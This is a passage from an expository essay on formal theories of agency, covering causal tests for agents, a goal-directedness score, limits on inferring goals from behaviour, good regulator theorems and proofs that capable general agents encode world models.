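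They proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

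0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose that the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will choose left.

Kenton and colleagues represent the situation with two layers of variables. The first contains what happens in one trial: the mouse's choice, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. The second contains the mechanisms, which determine how each of these depends on the others: the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese usually is. The test has three steps:

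1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and give the system a chance to learn about the change. See whether the policy changes.
2. If it does, repeat the experiment with the choice disconnected from its effects, for instance by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it does. If the policy no longer responds, the mouse was adapting for the sake of those effects, so its choice is a decision.
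3. To find out what the decision is for, disconnect each variable from whatever comes after it. If the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it stands, it stops caring about the ice, so its position was only a means. It goes on responding to changes in how it gets the cheese, because nothing comes after the cheese. The cheese is what the mouse values for its own sake.

We can run the same test on a thermostat that turns on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees. If we change the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on below 20 degrees, and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat's policy has not changed, so on its own it is not an agent. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have made a thermostat that turns it on when the room is too warm. If the switch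 had not been connected to anything, they would have had no reason to care what the heater did.

By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues concluded that the process of training a neural network with rewards is usually an agent, while the finished network is not. Dennett's definition would count AlphaGo's finished network as an agent, because we can predict its moves very well by assuming that it wants to win. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test because, if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would go on playing for territory until somebody retrained it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar would presumably fail too, because it would keep doing so if the sugar became poisonous, though a population of bacteria might adapt over many generations.

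Language models are a less clear case, because a model can read about a change and respond without retraining. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the definition for AI systems and calls the property "functional agency" to separate it from questions about experience. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model has functional agency, and for which goals.

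Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system, but only under the strong assumptions that the experimenter can change each mechanism in any way and that the agents respond optimally to every change. The proof therefore covers only ideal agents, and the procedure may mistake a real one, such as a mouse that is slow to learn, for a device.

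The test can still expose mistakes in reasoning about AI systems. Researchers had suggested that a system recommending articles or videos should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build such models from data on past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommendations. The system adapts to how its recommendations influence people, so by this definition it may be influencing them on purpose.

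### A measure of goal-directedness

The test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that answer can change for the same system depending on whether the modeller treats something as a mechanism or as an ordinary variable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's idea that goals should help with prediction to define a score.

To score a system, we first guess which variable is its decision and what utility function U it might be maximising. We then need to know how something with that goal would behave. It might be very competent or hardly competent at all, so MacDermott and colleagues considered every level of expected utility that the system could achieve. For each level, they took the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it, because this assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision,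 these policies have the form

π_β(d) = e^(βU(d)) / (the sum of e^(βU) over all the available actions)

where U(d) is the expected utility of action d, and β measures competence. When β is 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is infinite the system always takes the best one. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n)]

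where n is the number of available actions and the average is over the actions the system really takes. It measures how much better we can predict the system by assuming the goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose, for example, that a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, with a utility of 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The probability of going towards the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). If the mouse does this 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, which makes β equal to ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is

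0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

while a random guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. Because the logarithms are natural ones, the unit is the nat.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | Average log probability | Same for a random guess | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

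The score is an amount of evidence. If the second mouse goes towards the cheese in exactly 8 trials out of 10, that result is about 7 times more probable if it pursues the cheese with that degree of competence than if it moves at random. A system that makes more decisions or has more options can get a higher score because its behaviour can provide more evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged, and that the score is zero if the system can't affect the supposed goal. A cockerel that crows every morning therefore scores zero for the goal of making the sun rise, however well that goal would predict when it crows.

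The first result implies that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely a mouse is to do so well or so badly by accident. MacDermott and colleagues noted that the mouse that runs away could be given a negative score instead.

If we don't know a system's goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. We have to restrict which functions we try, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. The usual solution is to let utility depend only on other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, but the modeller has to choose them. If she leaves out the variable that the goal depends on, a very goal-directed system may get a low score.

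MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of 40 squares, where an agent tries to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score on the measure fell almost to zero. In a second experiment, they kept the agent's play optimal and enlarged the target it had to reach.

| Number of target squares | Score for the true goal | Best score found when the goal is unknown |
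|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal mostly falls as the target grows, because reaching a big target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The last column stays high because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the true one. The measure can therefore find a goal that describes a system's behavior well but differs from the one its designer gave it. In the first row, the search for an unknown goal scored 34.3, below the true goal's 37.8. It should have scored at least as high, provided that the neural network representing the possible goals could express the true one, so the search probably missed the best answer.

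A grid of 40 squares is very different from a language model. MacDermott and colleagues warned that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little, because the text is its action. In the *Utility Engineering* surveys, the models' answers did not bring about any of the outcomes they ranked, so by this measure the answers cannot show that the models are goal-directed towards those outcomes. To learn about a model's goals, researchers would have to let it act in an environment and measure what happens there. Calculating the score may be impractical when the environment is large.

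The score also applies only to the situations in which someone has observed the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different places. A goal that predicts a system's behavior well in one environment may fail in another, because it was only correlated with the system's true goal. Kenton and colleagues' experiments are better at detecting this because they change the environment.

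They are also better at separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect T only through S, its score for S is at least as high as its score for T. An agent that is trying to affect what happens next week must therefore also look as if it is trying to affect what happens tomorrow. This lets an observer test the agent without waiting a week, but the score doesn't show which of the two the agent cares about.

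### Goals and beliefs that fit any behaviour

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the system's actions affect the world. But people and animals act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) asked what happens if the theorist has to attribute beliefs as well as goals.

McGregor and colleagues imagined a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She can describe it in two ways. A mechanistic description gives the system internal states and rules for moving between them. What they call a normative-epistemic description gives it an imaginary environment to believe in and defines success there. The theorist may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if it behaves in the best possible way for succeeding at least once in the imaginary environment, regardless of its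 real environment.

One might expect only some systems to have a description of the second kind, but McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has one. For example, we can always attribute a goal that the system believes it can't affect, since any behaviour is then as good as any other. This description is useless for prediction because it doesn't favour any particular behaviour. They therefore also asked which systems have a description that only their own behaviour satisfies, and proved that these are exactly the deterministic ones:

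- If a system is deterministic, suppose it believes that it will lose all hope of success as soon as it does anything other than what it in fact does. Its actual behaviour is then the only best one.
- If a system behaves randomly, its behaviour is a mixture of several deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, each of these is too, so it can't be the only best behaviour.

A stone therefore has a perfectly accurate description in terms of goals and beliefs. McGregor and colleagues saw this as a challenge to anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. A defender of the Bayesian method can reply that "it believes it must do exactly what it does" is as complicated as a mechanical description and so deserves little weight. But the method then depends on how complexity is measured, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that their own framework provides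 no way to judge which of the permitted descriptions is better.

They also found that beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first step has a 90% chance of succeeding, which takes it to room X, and a 10% chance of failing, which takes it to room Y. The rooms look the same, and the agent doesn't find out whether it has succeeded. Action A brings success in room X, and action B brings success in room Y. The agent should choose B, because if it is in room X, it has already met its goal. An observer who doesn't know about the first step would conclude that the agent is sure it is in room Y, although a sensible agent would think this only 10% likely.

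### Why behaviour plus simplicity is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave the most general argument against reading goals from behaviour. They wanted to know whether an AI could learn what humans value by watching them. Humans make systematic mistakes, so the AI would have to infer two things at once: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. Her policy is then

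π = p(R)

and the AI has to work backwards from π to the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that it already knew the environment and the person's entire policy.

Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that policy whatever the person wants. This is true but not very worrying, since scientists always face many theories that fit their data and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and considered three strange pairs:

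- The person wants nothing, and her planner always produces π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 whenever she does what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 whenever she does what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of π itself. Each strange pair needs only π and a few extra instructions, so all three are about as simple as a pair that fits can be.

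A sensible pair also has an opposite that is almost as simple. We can multiply R by −1 and have the planner minimize this new reward instead of maximizing it. A chess champion might want to win and choose her moves well, or she might want to lose and always choose the move least likely to make her lose. Watching more games will not help, because both explanations predict the same moves in every position. The same ambiguity appears in MacDermott and colleagues' example of two mice, which get the same score for approaching and avoiding the cheese.

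Kahneman and Tversky's lottery experiments provide a more realistic example. We can attribute the majority's inconsistent choices to a flaw in their planner, if they gave too much weight to a one per cent risk, or to their reward, if they wanted to avoid regret. An adviser would help them correct their choices in the first case but not in the second.

An observer who only wants to predict what the respondents or the champion will do doesn't have to choose between the competing explanations, because they make the same predictions. Dennett could therefore accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result without giving up the intentional stance. But someone who wants to help a person get what she wants, or to find out what an AI would do if it became more capable, needs to separate the goal from the mistakes. If the chess champion became better at getting what she wants, she would win more games if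 her goal is to win, but lose them all if her goal is to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged two gaps in their argument. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, as it does for AIXI, and some contrived language would make the sensible pair the shortest. Second, they did not prove that the sensible pair is more complicated than the strange ones. They thought it must be, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias, and because people disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky's subjects, for example, disagreed about the right answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

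People nevertheless guess one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, such as what a reasonable person is likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They called these normative assumptions, and hoped that a few simple ones would be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data. Kenton and colleagues' proof also needs a normative assumption, since it requires agents to respond optimally.

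Resource-rational analysis might supply what is missing by treating apparent mistakes as the best use of a limited brain. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. The second objection applies if the theorist looks for the environment in which a bias would have been useful to our ancestors. It has less force in laboratory studies of anchoring, where the experimenter sets the penalties for time and for mistakes.

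A theorist can also look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about behaviour, and two systems that behave identically may work in different ways. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that reverse engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it is trying to influence, and that the answer could still hold in new environments. Suppose a researcher found that a network predicts how far from the cheese each move would leave it, then picks the move that would leave it closest. She could rule out the planner that ignores all rewards, because the network compares the consequences of its moves. She would still have to assume that the network is pursuing its goal rather than avoiding it, but few people would object to that.

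## What can be proved about every system that performs well?

Different goals, combined with different patterns of mistakes, can explain the same choices, so behaviour alone doesn't show what a system wants. But if we already know that a system is good at achieving certain goals, its behaviour may show what it knows about its environment. Several theorems show that if a system performs well, it has a model of the world.

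Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the effects of actions. In this section, it means information inside a system from which we can predict the effects of actions. A theorem might show that the system stores this information, or only that an observer could calculate it from the system's choices.

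### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed a research programme for proving such results. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or competition for profit. The theorem can describe just the best possible systems, or broad optima, without mentioning selection, and we then assume that selection will find them. Wentworth counted the coherence theorems and the Kelly criterion as early examples.

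He wanted these theorems to reveal the "type signature" of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature specifies what it takes in and gives back, but not how it works. Addition and multiplication have the same one, because both take two numbers and return a number. The type signature of an agent answers three questions:

- Representation: what are the agent's main parts, and what kind of mathematical object is each?
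- Interfaces: what passes between the parts, and between the agent and its environment?
- Embedding: how do these parts relate to the cells or circuits that the agent consists of?

For the coherence theorems, the parts are a utility function and a probability distribution. Both take as input the outcomes of bets defined in advance. The embedding is very weak, since the system only has to behave as if it had these parts. A selection theorem usually assumes some of these features and derives others.

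Wentworth suggested looking to biology for new theorems. For example, organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and a theorist could try to prove a general result about when a brain is worth having. He expected that good enough selection theorems would solve most of the hardest parts of alignment.

To predict that a real system will have a certain property, we need to know that selection produces systems that perform well, and that all systems that perform well have the property. The theorems about world models address only the second point.

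### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

Suppose the temperature outside a greenhouse is 5, 10 or 15 degrees, and a heater can raise the temperature inside by any amount. The regulator sees the outside temperature S and chooses a response R, and the result is Z = S + R. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if the result varies as little as possible, which they measured by its entropy:

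H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z)

This is zero, the best possible score, if the result is always the same. For example, a regulator scores zero if it adds 15, 10 or 5 degrees as needed to keep the greenhouse at 20.

A greenhouse might have two ways of reaching 20 degrees, such as turning up the heater or closing a vent. A regulator that chooses between them at random does no worse than one that always makes the same choice, but it is needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one response to each state of the system. They regarded this list of responses as a model of the system.

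That is a very weak kind of model. If the greenhouse is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the best regulator does the same thing every day, yet it would still count as a model of the weather. The definition of success is also odd, because a regulator that keeps the greenhouse at 40 degrees meets it perfectly even if the heat kills every plant. And since the regulator always has access to the exact state of the system, it needs no memory or prediction. In *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, Harwood added that the original paper makes misleading claims and doesn't clearly state what it proves.

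Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), where he wrote that the original might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. He made three changes:

1. The regulator sees only some evidence X about the state of the system.
2. It tries to maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy.
3. It has to condense X into a stored message M before it finds out which of several tasks it will face.

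Suppose a caretaker looks at the sky every evening and leaves himself a note for the morning. The chance of rain is 10% after a red sky, 40% after a grey one and 80% after a black one. If he only has to decide whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 50%, he can write the same note for red and grey skies. If he may also have to decide whether to hang out the washing, which is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is below 25%, he needs a different note for each of the three skies. If a pink sky also means a 10% chance of rain, he can write the same note for pink and red skies.

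Wentworth proved this in general. If the possible tasks are varied enough, and M contains no more information than the regulator needs, there is exactly one message for each probability distribution P(S | X) that the evidence can produce. This model is inside the system, because the regulator has to store something between seeing the evidence and learning its task. But Wentworth assumed this store exists, and the theorem doesn't determine its format, so the caretaker could write his note in any code. We also can't use the theorem to find out what a regulator would do without a task, because the tasks come from outside.

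Others have extended the theorem without assuming that the regulator stores anything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* keeps Conant and Ashby's aim of low entropy but allows the regulator imperfect knowledge. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, wanted a version that also covered the many artificial creatures that perform tasks apparently without a model. They proved that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The beliefs may be trivial and depend on the observer's interpretation, as in the framework that Virgo developed with McGregor. Their theorem therefore applies very widely, but it doesn't show that the agent stores anything.

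### Knowing what causes what

A caretaker who knows how often rain follows a red sky doesn't need to know why, as long as the climate stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes.

Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to give everyone in a ward a drug for a complication that a certain infection may cause. An accident has infected everyone in the ward, and she should give them the drug if more than half of them have the complication. We want to know what proportion p of infected people she expects to develop the complication, but we can only watch her decisions.

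We tell her that an earlier treatment has already cured some of the patients, chosen at random, and ask what she would do for each possible share. If she stops giving the drug once the share passes 37.5%, the complication among the other 62.5% must amount to half the ward:

0.625 × p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

A similar test in a ward where a vaccine has protected everyone from the infection might give 0.1. The difference shows that her decisions depend on whether the infection causes the complication, not just on whether the two tend to occur together.

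Richens and Everitt proved that this works for almost all environments. If an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, and after every random mixture of such changes, we can use its decisions to calculate a full causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the model may leave out some weak causes, and the model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret, which is the expected utility the agent loses.

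They called the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This means we can compute the model from the policy, but not that the agent stores the model as a separate part or consults it. They also assumed that we already know the agent's utility function. Finding the model doesn't help us check that assumption because, as they proved, someone with the model could use it to pursue any goal that depends on the same variables.

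The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment without retraining, though it is allowed to know what has changed. AlphaGo's finished network fails this condition, as it failed Kenton and colleagues' test. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as whether to take an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather. Richens and Everitt expected they could remove this last restriction.

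### How choices between goals reveal a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. The agent's actions can now affect the environment, which has a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose at random.

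Its goals consist of steps, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, either immediately, at the next moment or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine through a series of operations or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. Richens and colleagues assumed that for every goal of depth n or less,

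P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. They did not assume that the agent has coherent preferences or obeys any other axiom of rationality.

Suppose there is a stiff door in the robot's world that opens 70% of the time when the robot pushes it, and then swings shut. We don't know the figure of 70%. We give the robot a choice of two ways to succeed:

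- Press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The buttons only commit the robot to one alternative before it touches the door. The table shows the chances for four values of k.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
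| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

As we raise k, the best possible robot switches from blue to red at 7, so we estimate the probability as 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may press the worse button if that button is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This holds when k is 6 or 7, but not when it is 5 or 8. The robot must therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, we can build a complete model of the robot's environment.

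Richens and colleagues proved that if the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Pressing the button is one step and each push adds two, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. The maximum errors for the door are as follows:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.2 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10 pushes) | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.458 |
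| 201 (100 pushes) | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 (1,000 pushes) | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.046 |

An agent that achieves very deep goals only a tenth as often as it could must still have accurate information about the door. But the bound is much less useful for rare events. If one push in a thousand jams the door until the agent frees it, and the agent has a failure rate of 0.2 at depth 201, the error can be as large as 0.0035, three and a half times the probability of a jam. The agent may therefore act as if the door never jammed. A developer worried about rare disasters could not assume that a competent agent knows about them.

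### Agents that plan one step ahead

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can perform perfectly even if nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from its choices.

Suppose the robot only has to get through a door immediately, and can push or pull. It needs to know which action works more often, but it will push whether pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or pushing works 20% of the time and pulling 10%. If both actions work equally often, either choice is perfect, whatever their shared probability of success. With deeper goals, we can find the probability by asking the robot to compare different numbers of successes with the same action.

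The theorem also applies only to agents that are general in a fairly strong sense. It doesn't cover systems with a single goal, such as the bacterium that swims towards sugar, because we can't give them a series of artificial goals and watch where they switch.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They let agents learn from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then asked them to choose between goals. The table shows the average error in the probabilities the researchers recovered, for ten agents in each case.

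| Depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experienced agents gave better estimates. Deeper goals also helped, but increasing the depth beyond about 100 made almost no difference. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own misjudgments. In 10,000 steps an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

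The procedure worked well even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. This is encouraging, since real agents are likely to fail in this way too. But the agents were programs that built an explicit model from their experience and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model we already know is there. Testing agents without an explicit model would have been more informative, because the theorem's most surprising implication is about them.

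### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues concluded that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them. The robot with the red and blue buttons can't do this, because it must commit itself before it can try the door. If it could push the door a hundred times first, it could start out knowing nothing about the door and still choose well. A person new to a job who learns quickly from mistakes would at first fail the theorem's test of competence. So the theorem applies to agents that already know their environment, and it doesn't rule out general agents that know little at first but learn fast.

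An agent that is part of a much larger world can't meet the theorem's conditions for that whole world. Emmy, the embedded agent, has no room for an accurate model of everything around her, so the theorem implies that she does badly at some deep goals. Richens and colleagues similarly expected advanced AI to be limited by how well it can learn how its environment works. In practice an agent might accurately model a few important features, but the theorem would then apply only to goals about those features, and only if those features change in a regular way that doesn't depend on what the model leaves out.

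The agent also needs to know less than Richens and Everitt's doctor. Suppose that pressing a switch turns on a lamp and a buzzer together. A robot can achieve any goal involving the two without knowing which one triggers the other. It needs to know this only if someone might disconnect one of them. An agent therefore needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to cope with new goals.

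The theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Planning means working out what to do from a world model and a goal. Other researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model, and Richens and colleagues infer the world model from the agent's behaviour and its goal. Each method needs two of the three, so someone who has only observed an agent's behaviour can't use them to find both its goal and its world model. In the theorem, we choose the goals and the agent pursues whichever one we give it. This describes an obedient robot quite well, but we couldn't use the procedure on an AI that ignored our goals and pursued its own.

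### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent doesn't choose at random. If it can, its failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Below one half, we can still recover the probabilities, but less precisely. For 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.2, the maximum error for the door rises from about 0.05 to 0.08.

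The second assumption was that the agent always sees the state of its environment. Cifuentes proved that the theorem holds even if the agent sees nothing. A blindfolded robot can't tell whether it has reached the door, but the goals have no deadline, so it can wander at random until it happens to push the door the required number of times, though it may never find out that it has. It only needs to press the right button at the start, and for that it must know how often the door opens.

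Cifuentes pointed out that this depends on how we state the goals. If they refer to what the robot sees instead of what happens, a blindfolded robot doesn't need to know anything about the door. He also suspected that the result might fail if slow agents were penalised. Speed is a reason to be cautious about the original theorem too, because an agent that takes a century to find the door counts as fully competent, and nobody would select for an agent like that.

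He also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can press red and try to have the door open r times in a row, or press blue and try to have it stay shut on the first push. The second has a probability of 0.3. The first has a probability of 0.34 when r is 3 and 0.24 when r is 4, so the best robot presses red for 3 and blue for 4. From these two choices we learn that

p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p,

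which puts p between about 0.68 and 0.72. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n as the depth n increases, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The agent also has to be good at far fewer goals, which makes it more plausible that a real system would qualify.

### Must something that acts like an agent be built like one?

Wentworth wanted selection theorems to answer, among other questions, whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure, with a world model, a goal and some way of searching for actions that achieve the goal. Altair made this one of his research problems in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He thought that to succeed in a wide range of worlds, a system would have to work out which world it was in and choose its actions accordingly, and he asked how to prove this.

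The theorems about world models don't prove that an agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledged that theirs shows only that the policy encodes one. For example, a machine could pass all our tests with the ten-push door by storing a list of answers, with blue for k up to 6 and red from 7 upwards. We can work out from the list that the door opens about 70% of the time, but the machine doesn't represent this anywhere or calculate anything from it.

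A list soon becomes too long, however. A system that receives 100 yes-or-no observations, and has a separate answer for each possible series, needs about 1.3 × 10^30 entries. Any real system must use a shorter rule. For the door, a good rule is to press blue if k is less than about 0.7 times the number of pushes. This rule works for any number of pushes, and it contains the figure 0.7. Limited memory is therefore a reason to expect that a general agent will store something like a model, though the information may be spread across millions of numbers in a network. But the rule for the door is an amortised optimiser, meaning that most of the computation was done in advance. It doesn't search through possible actions, and it has no goal of its own.

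We can find out whether a particular system stores a model by looking inside it. Richens and Everitt discuss a neural network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they changed this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the new position. This is better evidence of a stored model than any of the theorems provide, but it applies to only one network.

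Altair's question is also harder than the ones the theorems answer. Richens and Everitt's agents may know what has changed in their environment, and the agents in the later theorems already know their environment, which is fixed. Altair asked about systems that have to find out which world they are in. Biological evolution, one of his examples of what a theory of optimisation should explain, has adapted organisms to deserts, hot springs and the deep sea without predicting anything. It did this by producing enormous numbers of organisms, most of which die without descendants. A proof that success in many worlds requires a world model would therefore have to exclude this kind of trial and error, for example by limiting how long the system may take or how often it may fail.

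## Why would a formal description of intelligent systems help in building them?

The theorems about world models describe what a competent system must know. A builder can't turn them into a competent system, let alone a safe one, and it isn't obvious that any description would let her do so. MacDermott observed that writing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how some program plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules of chess. Finishing the summary might bring them no closer to writing a good program.

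DragonGod, a forum writer who also goes by Cinera, thinks the right kind of description would help in building intelligent systems, a term he uses for more than agents. His profile page lists his interest as "descriptive formal theories of intelligent systems" with "a bias towards constructive theories". He has made his case only in scattered forum posts and comments, written mostly around the start of 2023.

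### The argument

Put together, the pieces run like this:

1. A theory of safety is useless unless it describes the systems it is supposed to make safe.
2. Nobody can derive such a theory from mathematics alone, because what a system can learn, and at what cost, depends on the universe it is in.
3. Theorists should therefore start from assumptions that real systems meet, and prove theorems from those.
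4. The theorems will also hold for systems that nobody has built or tested, provided these meet the assumptions.
5. Every intelligent system is the product of an optimisation process, such as natural selection, the training of a neural network, or human design.
6. So some of the theorems can be about what an optimisation process produces when it selects for a given objective.
7. A builder who knows this can choose an objective and an environment that will produce a system with the properties she wants.

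DragonGod made each of these claims somewhere, but their order and the inferences between them are a reconstruction. He wrote only one sentence about the step from description to building, in the comments on his *Why Theorems? A Brief Defence*, where he said he would use results about selection to design training that selects for safety. The argument also assumes, though he did not discuss it, that the builder can set up the objective the theorem calls for and that the system will keep the desired property after training.

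The first claim is too strong. A safety theory needs a definition of safety, such as "the system lets people switch it off", and this definition is a norm that no existing system has to satisfy. DragonGod needs the weaker claim that a theory can't show how to meet the norm without describing the system accurately. His example was the coherence theorems. Besides completeness, he listed two of their assumptions that people violate: that preferences stay the same over time, and that they don't depend on the chooser's history. Someone violates the second if she keeps her old mug but would have picked a different one in the shop.

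For the claim about the universe, he pointed to the extreme case of a world that is completely random. Suppose a learner in such a world watches ten tosses of a fair coin and predicts the eleventh. Any rule for predicting the last toss is right in exactly 1,024 of the 2,048 equally likely sequences of eleven tosses. If each toss instead had a 90% chance of repeating the previous one, the rule "same again" would be right 90% of the time, but if that chance were 10%, the rule would be right only 10% of the time. We can derive all three results mathematically, but we need observation to learn which kind of world we live in. DragonGod thought we also need observation to learn how well learning carries over to new problems and which shortcuts exist for common ones. He wrote on his profile page that we can't develop an adequate theory "from the null string as input", where the null string is an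 empty text.

AIXI requires only one assumption about the universe, that a computer could simulate it. This assumption is so weak that the resulting agent can't run on any computer, and its behaviour depends on the choice of programming language. To say anything about fast, limited learners, we would need to know more about what they have to learn.

### What complexity theory does for algorithms

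Wentworth's selection theorems describe what selection for good performance produces. DragonGod hoped they would do for AI safety what complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, does for algorithms. His favourite result in complexity theory is the lower bound on sorting, the earlier example of a theorem about every program of a certain kind.

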